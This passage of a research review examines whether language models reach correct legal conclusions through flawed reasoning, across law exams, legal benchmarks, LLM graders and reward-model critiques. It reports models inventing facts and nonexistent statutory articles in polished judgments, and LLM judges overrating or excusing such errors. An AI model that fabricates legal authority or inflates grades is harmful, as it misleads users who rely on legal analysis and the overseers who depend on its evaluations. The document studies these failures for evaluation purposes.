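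The essays fell short mainly in their analysis. As *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) summarizes the findings, ChatGPT wrote clearly and stated many rules accurately, but often missed key issues or applied the law without enough depth. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, showed a similar weakness in LegalBench, where many of its error-free explanations didn't connect the rule to the facts, a failure that a multiple-choice question would not have penalized.

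Language models' grades rose quickly over the next two years. Andrew Blair-Stanek and other professors at the University of Maryland had found that GPT-4-turbo's exam answers would earn between a D and a B+. In spring 2025 they gave eight exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (The Faculty Lounge, 2025) reported that o3 received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B.

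The B was in administrative law, and the professors attribute it to o3's use of a rule that no longer existed. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, after o3's training data ended. An answer based on *Chevron* could still reach the right conclusion, because a court that reads the statute for itself may agree with the agency, but it would deserve to lose marks for using the wrong rule. A letter grade combines the conclusion and the analysis, so it can't show whether o3 lost marks for its reasoning despite reaching the right conclusion.

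The Maryland professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which received two A+s, five other grades in the A range, and a B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that GPT-5.5 didn't noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. That judgment depends on excusing o3's two lowest grades, one because of the *Chevron* problem and the other because of a human error. A simple average of the letter grades puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead.

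The professors acknowledge that the result may be noise. Eight exams a year is a small sample, and professors don't grade very consistently. *SoK* cites a test in which 17 American law professors marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. Agreement between any one professor and the rest was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. A small change in a model's grades could therefore reflect who marked the exams rather than a change in the quality of its legal analysis.

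## Legal practice benchmarks that score the conclusion and the reasoning separately

Unlike law school grades, the scores in four studies from 2026 at least partly separate the conclusion from the analysis, and the tasks are closer to a lawyer's daily work. None reports how often a right conclusion came with failed reasoning, but one gives enough data to calculate something close. In that study, at least 61% of the answers with the right central conclusion fell short on something else. An answer fails there if it leaves out a single point, and the same answers would score much better under a more lenient rule.

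The studies differ in how they treat the conclusion. *PLawBench* scores it separately from facts, reasoning and statutes. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conclusion is one of several criteria, and an answer must meet them all. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns the conclusion in advance, so a model can earn marks only for its argument. Raina and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 on European free-speech cases, compare the model's conclusion with the court's ruling and rate its analysis separately.

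| Study | Tasks | Models | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLawBench* | 850 tasks in Chinese law, 750 of them case analyses | 24 | Gemini 3 Pro, compared with legal experts on a sample |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 413 research questions in US law | 13 | GPT-5.4, compared with three attorneys on 45 answers |
| Han and colleagues | 276 prompts from 56 Chinese judgments, and 861 exam questions | 28 | GPT-5.5, compared with two lawyers on 10 of the case prompts |
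| Raina and colleagues | 22 judgments | 1 | Three senior law students |

### Ten marks out of eighty for the conclusion

In a case analysis for *PLawBench*, a model has to state its conclusion first, then the facts, its reasoning and the relevant statutes. Each question has its own rubric, with about 14 items on average.

One question concerns a couple who divorced on paper, so that they could qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental housing, and then went on living together. They disagree over lottery winnings. The gold answer is that each owns half, and that a payment of 250,000 yuan connected with a home doesn't reduce either share. One model's answer received these marks:

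| Part | Marks | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 of 10 | Nothing |
| Facts | 10 of 20 | The reason for the divorce |
| Reasoning | 24 of 30 | Whether a receipt was invalid because of a serious mistake (the answer considered only fraud) |
| Statutes | 5 of 20 | The article on dividing jointly owned property |
| Total | 49 of 80 | |

The same answer received 76.5 out of 80 from a judge that had no rubric, so nearly all of its weaknesses disappeared.

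*PLawBench* gives the conclusion only an eighth of the marks here, so we can't tell from a total of 49 whether the conclusion was right. An answer that got the conclusion wrong and everything else right would score 70, far more than this one. The Thai bar examiners' scheme prevents that by capping an answer with the wrong conclusion at 4 marks out of 10.

The separate scores are more informative. The table shows the percentage of available marks that four of the models earned on the case analyses:

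| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.8 | 67.9 | 34.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 53.6 |

All four scored lower on reasoning than on conclusions. But these scores are averages over all answers, and *PLawBench* doesn't report how the two combine in individual answers.

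The average scores don't establish how many right conclusions came with incomplete reasoning, because the rubrics give partial credit for conclusions. In a debt case, for example, leaving out the amount owed loses two of five marks. If every conclusion earned either full marks or none, GPT-5.2 would have reached the right conclusion in 69.9% of cases, and at most 60.4% of its answers could have full marks for reasoning. At least 14% of its right conclusions would then have come with incomplete reasoning, compared with at least 37% for GPT-4o and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5. With partial credit, fewer conclusions were fully right than the averages suggest, so the true minimums are lower, possibly zero.

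The scores also depend on Gemini 3 Pro, which graded every answer, including its own. On a sample of the case analyses, its marks correlated at 0.81 with those of legal experts.

### Steps that must come in order

For some questions, a model earns the reasoning marks only if it takes the steps in the right order. One such question is whether a seller of cryptocurrency mining machines must return the buyer's money with interest. The buyer paid 50,000 yuan, including 2,000 for shipping, and refused delivery because the machines weren't the agreed model.

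The rubric requires the model to decide whether the contract was valid, then what the seller must return, then whether interest is due. One model skipped the first step and assumed that no law prohibited the sale. It treated the wrong delivery as a breach of contract and supported the claim for interest. According to *PLawBench*, restrictions on trading these machines make the contract void. The seller must therefore return the price, and the decision on interest must consider both parties' fault in making an illegal deal.

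Both arguments lead to a refund of the price, so the language model could be right about the refund despite its false premise. If the seller had delivered what was agreed, only the argument that the contract was void would still lead to a refund, because there would be no breach.

The strongest models scored roughly 6–8% lower on reasoning when the order mattered. The paper interprets this as a sign of fragile reasoning. That may be right, but questions with a fixed order could also be harder, and the rule itself lowers scores because it gives no credit for sound steps in the wrong order. GPT-4o's score fell only 0.2%, probably because it was already so low.

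### One missing point fails the answer

Drozdov and colleagues tested agents, which were models that could search the web and case law and read the results before answering. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions. The rubrics average about nine criteria, each weighted 1, 2 or 3, and at least one criterion of weight 3 covers the central legal conclusion.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every source it cites checks out. The study also reports partial credit, which is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns:

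| Model | Answers that passed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27.2% | 78.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers scored less than five points below Claude Opus 4.8's on partial credit, but the same answers passed barely half as often.

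Partial credit can also make an answer look better researched than it is. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the rubric's weight, but only 8.7% of its answers passed.

We can estimate how often a right conclusion came with some other failure, because Drozdov and colleagues report that 29.5% of answers missed at least one criterion of weight 3. Out of every 1,000 answers, then, about 705 met all the weight-3 criteria. These 705 divide as follows:

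- 272 passed.
- 43 met every criterion but failed the source check.
- 390 missed at least one criterion of lower weight.

Of the 705 answers that met all the most important criteria, 433 (61%) still failed. Some rubrics have several of these criteria, which carry a weight of 3, and an answer can miss one while getting the central conclusion right. So at least 705 answers reached the right conclusion, and at least 61% of the answers that did failed on something else.

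This figure also counts omissions, unlike the flawed share for LegalBench, where a grader looked for errors in an explanation. The lower-weight criteria often require a particular statute, leading case or interpretation, and an answer can leave one out without saying anything false. A grader who counted only errors would find fewer flawed answers, but Drozdov and colleagues don't separate omissions from misapplied rules, so we can't tell how many fewer.

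The pass rate also falls sharply as rubrics get longer, from 41.8% for questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% for those with thirteen or more. Questions with longer rubrics may be harder, but they also give a model more chances to fail, as the longer problems in LegalBench did. An attorney who split one criterion into two could lower the pass rate even if the answers stayed the same.

The mistakes of the grader, GPT-5.4, matter for the same reason. It wrongly failed an answer on 7.0% of the criteria that attorneys also graded and wrongly passed one on 5.6%, so the reported pass rates are probably a little too low. Its overall pass-or-fail result matched the attorneys' majority for 86.7% of answers, about as often as an individual attorney's did.

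One of the questions shows how different the failures can be. A Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company, which bought them from a manufacturer the trucking company had chosen. The trailers break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt and won't honor its warranty. The model must decide whether the trucking company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. Under the lease, the payments are "absolute and unconditional" and complaints about the equipment go to the manufacturer. This wording suggests "no" on both points, so a model could guess the outcome without knowing the law on such leases.

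The rubric for this question has 12 criteria. Five models passed, and three of the others failed in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight sources that all checked out, but missed one criterion.
- Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria but cited no sources.
- Grok 4.3 earned 76% of the rubric's weight and never searched the case-law database.

All three count as failures. A lawyer could probably complete the Claude answer in minutes, but would have to find support for every legal statement in the Kimi answer.

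### Arguing for an assigned result

Han and colleagues took 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese judgments and wrote two prompts for each, one instructing the model to support the court's decision on the issue and one instructing it to oppose that decision. Because the prompt assigns the conclusion, no verdict counts as right or wrong, so the study can't produce a flawed share. It does show how well models argue when they get no credit for choosing the right side.

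Each answer receives three scores from 0 to 4. They cover the relevance of the legal authorities it cites, how well it keeps to the prompt (including the assigned side and the given facts), and the validity of its argument. The final score is their average, converted to a scale of 100. Certain failures limit the scores:

| Failure | Effect on the scores | Highest possible final score |
|---|---|---|
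| Argues for the wrong side | 0 for keeping to the prompt, at most 2 for argument | 50 |
| Cites no legal authority | 0 for authorities, at most 2 for keeping to the prompt | 50 |
| Invents important facts | At most 1 for keeping to the prompt | 75 |

An answer with serious fabrications can therefore still score well. In one prompt, the patient in a medical malpractice case objected to an expert appraisal and asked for a new one. The court refused, and the model had to defend the refusal. Under the relevant rule, a court orders a new appraisal only on certain grounds, such as a serious procedural violation or a clear lack of basis for the appraisal.

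Qwen3 235B cited suitable authority, but then wrote that the appraisers had examined all the outpatient, emergency and electrocardiogram records and had analyzed causation point by point. None of this was in the prompt. The answer scored 4 for authorities, 1 for keeping to the prompt and 3 for argument, giving an overall score of 67 out of 100.

A score of 3 for the argument seems generous. The rule concerns whether the appraisal followed proper procedure and had a sound basis, and the invented details are there to show that it did. Without them, the argument loses much of its support. In LegalBench, by contrast, Claude-1 invented a domicile for the bicycle seller that the conclusion didn't need, and the grader failed the whole explanation.

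The results from Han and colleagues also show that the share of answers counted as sound depends heavily on the standard used. The 28 models produced 7,728 answers to the case prompts, with an average final score of 73 out of 100. Only 8.5% of the answers received full marks on all three scores, while between 43% and 57% received at least 3 on each. The range is wide because the paper lists only the most common combinations of scores.

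Changing the rubric also had a large effect. Han and colleagues tried three versions on 200 answers that a lawyer had also graded. The LLM judge's average score was 76.8 with the original checklist, 56.3 with a stricter rubric and 71.3 with the final one, while the lawyer's was 75.5. Despite the close averages, the judge agreed only weakly with lawyers on individual answers, with a correlation of 0.31 when the study compared it with two lawyers on 280 answers.

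The judge and human reviewers agreed much more closely on answers to 80 of the exam questions (0.91), where both had a reference answer. Each exam answer receives one score for its conclusion and reasoning together, so this part of the study doesn't show what share of correct conclusions came with flawed reasoning either. Models that did well on the exams usually did well on the cases, with a correlation of 0.82, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 85 on the exams and 74 on the cases, while GLM-5.3 scored 76 and 83.

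### Whether each step appears, and how fully

Besides rating how fully GPT-5.4 dealt with each of the European court's four steps, the students in the study by Raina and colleagues recorded whether the step appeared at all. The results differed somewhat among the three prompts:

| Prompt | Steps present | Average rating for fullness (out of 5) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy given | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
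| The four steps, written by a legal expert | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| A strategy that the model drew from the court's own guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The expert's prompt produced the most complete analysis but did not produce more correct verdicts. With 22 cases, the difference between 82% and 77% is one case.

The study doesn't report how many right verdicts came with poor analysis. Answers with right verdicts had an average rating of 4.27, so at most 37% of them could have been rated 3 or lower. A larger share would pull the average below 4.27 even if all the rest had perfect scores. But the rating mainly measures how fully an answer covers the court's points, and a thorough answer can still contain an error. Raina and colleagues released their ratings, so anyone could count the right verdicts with a poorly rated step.

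In the case they describe in most detail, GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong verdict. A Turkish prison withheld internet printouts that relatives had sent to a prisoner named Tergek, who said they contained physiotherapy exercises and course materials. The court found no violation of free expression, accepting that checking large numbers of printouts would overburden the staff and that such papers could carry hidden messages. The model predicted a violation with all three prompts, mainly because the prison hadn't examined the printouts' contents.

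The students rated two of these answers and gave both 2 out of 5 on whether the restriction was necessary. They also gave the answer to the expert's prompt a low rating on whether the restriction was lawful, because the answer leaned toward "unlawful" without deciding. That rating seems a little harsh. The court treated the restriction as lawful because neither side disputed it, and GPT-5.4 didn't have that information.

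The published version of the expert's prompt gets the law backwards in its last step, which is to predict a violation if the restriction was necessary in a democratic society and no violation if it wasn't. If GPT-5.4 had followed this instruction, it should have gotten most of the cases that depended on necessity wrong, but it got 17 of the 22 cases right. In Tergek's case, it found the restriction unnecessary and predicted a violation, contrary to the instruction. If the prompt used in the experiment had the same mistake, GPT-5.4 either corrected the rule without saying so or tended to predict violations regardless of the prompt. Its verdicts fit both explanations, because the court found violations in 77% of the cases.

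### Older and newer models on the same tasks

GPT-4's estimated flawed share was about 9% in LegalBench, compared with 61% for the research questions. LegalBench supplied the rule and used easy cases, whereas the agents had to find the law themselves and meet about nine criteria, so the gap doesn't show that newer models reason worse. Models would have to take the same test to show whether they have improved.

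*PLawBench* scores conclusions, reasoning and statutes separately. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models in the civil procedure study, but it had the lowest reasoning score of the 24 models tested here, below even a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. (The Qwen model may have had an advantage, since the questions are in Chinese and about Chinese law.) From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, scores rose by 15 points for conclusions, 26 for reasoning and 33 for statutes, so a test that graded only conclusions would have missed much of the improvement.

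The exam and case scores from Han and colleagues show something similar. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but Grok 4.5 scored 10 points higher on the cases, mostly because it cited more relevant authorities. The two lawyers saw a difference of only about 2 points between the models on their smaller sample, so the real improvement may be modest.

Agents have also improved at legal research since the summer. On November 5, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard for the same benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5 with 55.29% each. On the 208-question test set, that is a lead of one question (116 correct answers to 115). The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8's 42.9% is approximate because that figure covers all 413 questions.

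The higher pass rate limits how often a right conclusion can come with another failure. Only 44% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers failed at all, so at most 44% could have combined a right central conclusion with another failure. The same limit for Claude Opus 4.8 is 57%. The average of 61% across the 13 earlier models is therefore too high for the best current ones, at least on these questions.

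## Whether machine graders notice flawed legal analysis

Language models did most of the grading in the legal practice benchmarks, mainly because lawyers are slow and expensive. If models could grade reliably, researchers could measure within days of a new model's release what share of its legal analysis is flawed.

With a detailed rubric, a good model's marks for law exam essays follow a professor's closely. This doesn't show that the model notices when a right conclusion rests on bad analysis, because a few such essays hardly affect the overall agreement. In a Polish study, an LLM grader gave its highest mark to a judgment with the right outcome but badly flawed reasoning.

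### A professor's marks and a model's

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared models' grades with professors' grades on exams in four subjects at highly ranked US law schools. With a detailed rubric, the correlation was as high as 0.93. According to a summary in *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), the study used GPT-5 and 205 student answers, and the correlation was as high as 0.80 without explicit guidance.

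The difference between 0.80 and 0.93 is larger than it looks. If the professor's marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best prediction of them from the model's marks would typically miss by about 6 points at a correlation of 0.80 and by about 4 at 0.93. These are the highest correlations the study found, so typical ones were presumably lower.

The project grew out of an informal trial. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Eric Posner, one of the researchers, had ChatGPT grade a contracts exam after he had released the grades. ChatGPT's grades correlated highly with the released ones, although Posner had given it little guidance. The correlation doesn't show whether the model recognized good contract law or relied on features that go with good answers, such as length.

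Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) reports the conclusion that models can "roughly approximate the grading of a law professor," which is a weaker claim than the headline. Cope and colleagues suggest using models to check professors' grading and to give students feedback on practice exams. Daniel Schwarcz, another of the researchers, told ABA Journal that professors should grade on their own first and then use a model to look for discrepancies. A benchmark graded only by a model has no human grades for comparison, so nobody would notice such discrepancies.

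### German exams and a stricter measure

Correlation ignores the overall level of the marks, so it would stay the same if a model gave every student 20 points too many. Al Zubaer and colleagues therefore used quadratic weighted kappa, which works like the Krippendorff's alpha in the Thai study but compares each model grade with a human one. It is 1 if the grades always match and 0 if they match no better than shuffled grades would. Because it squares the differences, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

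Al Zubaer and colleagues tested 27 models on 87 student answers, which German examiners had graded from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. Sixteen answers came from a five-hour mock exam in public law, about a resident who challenges an order under a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The other 71 came from a take-home assignment in criminal law. The table shows how two of the models' agreement with the examiners changed as they received more information:

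| Information given | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-4o, public law | GPT-4o, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Rubric and sample solution | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

GPT-5 had the best result in both subjects. Its agreement of 0.91 in public law equals that between the course instructor and human assistants who used the rubric. On average, the rubric helped the models more than the sample solution did, although the solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues infer that models mainly need the point value of each part of an answer. But GPT-4o gained more from the solution, and GPT-5.1's agreement in public law fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when it received everything.

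Even with a kappa of 0.91, a grader can make large errors on individual answers. GPT-5 matched the instructor's grade exactly on 29% of the public law answers and was at least two points off on 33%. In criminal law, it matched the examiner's grade on 12% and was at least two points off on 58%. The criminal law answers were about four times as long, and students had months to research them. A lawyer's memo probably resembles these answers more than it resembles a timed exam, so the criminal law result may be the better guide to legal practice.

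The rubric may also explain why good agreement doesn't guarantee that a model notices errors. The criminal law rubric lists the elements that earn points, and the grader adds up the points. A model can search an answer for those elements without checking whether the rest is true. If a student invents a fact that nobody anticipated, the rubric has no entry for it. The sample solution included some notes on how to treat mistakes, which may be one reason most of the stronger models did best with both documents.

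### Closer to the experts than another expert

*LEXAM* tests whether its panel of LLM judges can replace a human expert. Three Swiss lawyers with doctoral-level training each spent about ten hours scoring the same 50 model answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 on average and differed by about two points.

The test leaves out each of the three experts in turn. For each answer, the panel wins if its score is closer than the left-out expert's to the average of the other two experts' scores. The panel won on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three rounds, or 71% overall. *LEXAM* treats this as statistical justification for using the panel instead of people.

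The panel's 71% should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because a program that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have been closer to the average than the left-out expert about 51% of the time. Middling scores are seldom far from an average. One of the panel's three judges, Qwen3-32B, scored only 53% on its own. Neither that program nor Qwen3-32B passed the formal test, which requires a statistically significant advantage over the experts. The panel did pass, so it has some skill.

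The test also penalizes an expert who notices a flaw that the others miss or excuse. In the Thai study, leaving out the strict examiner A would let any lenient judge win the comparison on all three contested answers, even if A was right.

Taking the lowest of the panel's three scores worked better than using any one judge alone (GPT-4o did best individually, at 66%). This suggests that the judges usually erred by being too generous, since taking the lowest score should help mainly in that case.

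### How a correlation of 0.93 can hide every flawed answer

Suppose a professor and a model each mark the same 40 essays out of 10:

| Essays | Conclusion | Analysis | Professor's mark | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Right | Sound and full | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | Right | Sound but thin | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 3 | 8 |
| 14 | Wrong | Weak | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the professor's marks and the model's is 0.93, as is the quadratic weighted kappa. But the model missed both essays that reach the right conclusion through wrong analysis. Those two are 8% of the 26 essays with right conclusions, so the rate of flawed analysis among them would be zero if calculated from the model's marks. The correlation depends almost entirely on the other 38 essays, most of which are easy to tell apart.

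Suppose a second model gives both flawed essays the correct 3 marks but is less precise on the rest. It is one mark off on the best essays and two marks off on all the others, too high half the time and too low the other half. Its marks have a correlation of only 0.86 with the professor's. Researchers who chose a judge by correlation would pick the first model, although only the second can measure the share of flawed essays.

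Real exam essays make the problem worse because they usually raise several issues. A student who misapplies one rule may lose only a few marks out of 100, so a model can miss the mistake and still give nearly the right total.

### Three polished judgments that failed

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The marking scheme gives much more weight to choosing and applying the right law than to the outcome. Candidates need 50 marks out of 100 to pass, but a judgment with a fundamental error fails regardless of its marks.

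In the exam case, a public authority rejected a company's bid because one document was incomplete. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, the authority should have asked the company to complete the document, so the company wins its appeal. Article 107(3) restricts such additions, but it didn't apply because the incomplete document didn't affect how the authority compared the bids.

The exam's official committee graded judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments with the committee's criteria and an answer key:

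| Model | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Legal provisions (out of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The judgments impressed the committee too at first, because they looked like professional legal documents. On closer reading, its members found invented articles, irrelevant case law and contradictory arguments. They said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." All three judgments also had fundamental errors that would have disqualified a human candidate.

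Claude's judgment is the clearest example of a right verdict with flawed reasoning. The committee found the outcome largely correct, but also found that the judgment cited articles that don't exist, misread Article 107(3) and assessed procedural deadlines wrongly. GPT-4o wrote that the provisions were "correctly referenced" and ranked this judgment first.

A machine grader can identify an error and still treat it as unimportant. GPT-4o identified the main error in Bielik's judgment, which relied on Article 107(3) instead of 107(2), but called it "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two marks. The committee said that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue.

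The correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, the same as the best result that Al Zubaer and colleagues report in *Grading Machines* without explicit guidance. Three judgments are far too few for the number to mean much, but they show that a correlation can be high even when the marks themselves are far apart. GPT-4o passed all three failing judgments and gave them 51 to 77 points more than the committee did. Quadratic weighted kappa, which takes the level of the marks into account, is 0.01.

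Karp and colleagues conclude that using LLM judges in law without human checks is premature and potentially hazardous. Their evidence is strong for GPT-4o with this prompt but weaker for LLM judges in general. GPT-4o also graded the German answers poorly, whereas GPT-5 did much better with the same information, so a current model might well have caught more. The committee knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter, although its members denied this. Some strictness is possible, since every model received zero for legal provisions, but it could hardly explain a gap of 28 marks out of 30.

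### Models that look for planted errors

A grader may miss an error when awarding marks but find it when asked to look for errors. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on Chinese criminal judgments, some containing errors that graduate students had planted with a prosecutor's guidance. The models had to say whether each judgment contained an error, whether the error concerned the charge, the prison term or the fine, and what the correct decision was.

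In one example, a defendant took a deposit for land that the defendant had no right to sell, and used other people's property documents to borrow money. The court convicted the defendant of contract fraud and imposed a prison term of three years and six months and a fine of 5,000 yuan. The altered judgment changes the conviction to ordinary fraud, adds three months to the prison term and raises the fine to 80,000 yuan.

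The table shows five of the models. The figures for finding errors are balanced accuracy, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Model | Finding errors | Naming the type | Correcting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 89.8% | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88.8% | 91.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 89.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 89.4% | 50.9% |
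| LawLLM-7B | 53.8% | 39.9% | 31.3% |

The scores for naming the type are somewhat too high because they leave out responses that the scoring program couldn't read. Most of these models found errors much more reliably than they corrected them. GPT-5.1 scored nearly 86% for finding errors but gave the right correction only about half the time. A model can flag a fine as suspicious without having learned the legal range. People were better than Qwen3-Max at correcting the judgments. On a sample of 150, people scored 70 on the study's combined measure and Qwen3-Max scored 54, although their scores for finding errors were almost the same.

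GPT-4o did well on *AR-BENCH* but badly in the Polish study. The wording of the task may partly explain the difference, since models in *AR-BENCH* had to decide whether an error existed, while GPT-4o in the Polish study had to award points under eight headings. The planted errors in *AR-BENCH* were also narrower, and each appeared in a short judgment. But asking directly for errors can produce false alarms. GPT-4o flagged many sound answers when it served as the judge in the civil procedure study.

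Li and colleagues also varied the text they gave Qwen3-Max. It classified 91.8% of judgments correctly when given only the facts and the decision, and 94.6% when also given the altered reasoning. It reached 97.1% when given the court's original, sound reasoning with the altered decision, probably because the two contradicted each other. Adding the relevant statutes lowered the score slightly in both cases.

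Every planted error changes the charge, the prison term or the fine. The benchmark therefore tests whether models notice wrong outcomes. A model could do well by working out the right sentence and comparing it with the court's, but that method would miss every judgment that reaches the right sentence for a bad reason.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would use only answers that reach the right verdict. Lawyers would label the reasoning in each answer as sound or flawed, and a model would then do the same without seeing the lawyers' labels. A model that graded only by the verdict would do no better than chance.

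The test should report both the share of flawed answers that the model rejects and the share of sound answers that it accepts, because a model that rejects everything would catch every flaw. The results should also separate kinds of flaw, since a model that catches reversed rules but ignores missing conditions would still be useful for some purposes. The Polish case shows that researchers also need to check how severely the model rates each flaw.

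Researchers could create flawed answers by editing sound ones. For example, they could change the kettle answer to say that 40 days is within the 30-day limit, but keep the missing receipt as the reason for the refusal. This takes little work, and the researchers know exactly where the error is, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. They could instead collect real model answers that lawyers have marked as flawed. If one in ten right answers has flawed reasoning, the lawyers would have to read about 2,000 right answers to find 200 flawed ones. If a grader caught 80% of those 200, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the same catch rate on only 15 flawed answers.

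None of the studies discussed so far tested this on enough legal answers to give a useful result, though other studies may have. In the civil procedure study, the students found only 15 right verdicts with flawed reasoning. The Thai study had three possible cases, and none of its 26 LLM judges was as strict as examiner A, but the examiners disagreed with each other. The Polish study had one clear case, which GPT-4o missed.

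The quickest way to run a larger test may be to adapt *AR-BENCH*. For one type of error, the students deleted a mitigating or aggravating factor from the court's reasoning and changed the defendant's sentence to match. Restoring the original sentence but leaving the factor out would produce a right outcome with reasoning that lacks a step that helped justify it.

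## How often AI labelers prefer the right response for a wrong reason

An AI labeler is also a grader, since it chooses the better of two responses. Several studies from 2026 checked the reasons models gave for their right choices, mostly using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. On that dataset, models gave flawed reasons for 6% to 59% of their right choices.

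The figure depends on the model and on what counts as a flawed reason. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one study found flawed reasons 26% of the time and another found them 12% of the time. The HelpSteer3 dataset covers conversation, code, science and several languages, but not law. The models also had to predict which response people would prefer, without a constitution to apply, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI labelers.

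### Good advice, preferred for its bullet points

Most of this research concerns generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train them to pick the response that people preferred, without grading the critique.

In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user froze during a presentation. Response A sympathizes and lists advice in bullet points. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. Response A is better because it is kinder. A model that picks A because bullet points are easy to scan has made the right choice for the wrong reason, and it would pick the colder response if that one had the bullet points instead.

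Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one to decide whether the critique was sound. The paper's summary is that flawed critiques accompany 20–30% of correct choices, but two of the three models it singles out did worse:

| Model | Right choices | Flawed share | Share of right choices that guessing would explain |
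|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
| RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

The last column shows roughly how many right choices were lucky guesses, estimated from the number of wrong choices, as for the civil procedure questions. A guess between two options is as likely to be right as wrong, so each wrong choice suggests one lucky right one. Luck could account for most of the flawed critiques from Gemini and Claude, and for all of those from RM-R1. But preferences are partly a matter of taste, and a model can disagree with the annotators for good reasons, so the models probably guessed less often than this estimate suggests.

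### Why mathematics looks different

Zongqi Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 500 mathematics problems and found almost no right answers with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem can have any number as its answer, so faulty reasoning seldom produces the right one. A comparison of two responses has only two outcomes, so faulty reasoning is much more likely to reach the right one by chance.

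Developers who train models on mathematics often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Zongqi Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can do the same for preferences, because the task is to compare two responses. That seems too strong, since a developer could ask for the best of four responses instead of the better of two. If Gemini chose at random whenever it couldn't identify the right response, this would cut its share of lucky choices from 22% to about 12%.

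The argument about two-way choices is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having only two options, because Gemini graded the two tasks differently. It checked whether the mathematical reasoning was valid, but it checked preference critiques for resemblance to what a person had written. An unusual but valid derivation can therefore pass, while a valid critique fails if it raises different points from the human one. Some of the contrast must come from this difference in grading. A better test would give models the same mathematics problems with two candidate answers and count the right choices that came with invalid reasoning.

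### A check on 49 critiques

To compare critiques, Zongqi Wang and colleagues have a model pick out the key arguments on each side, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. It then calculates an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

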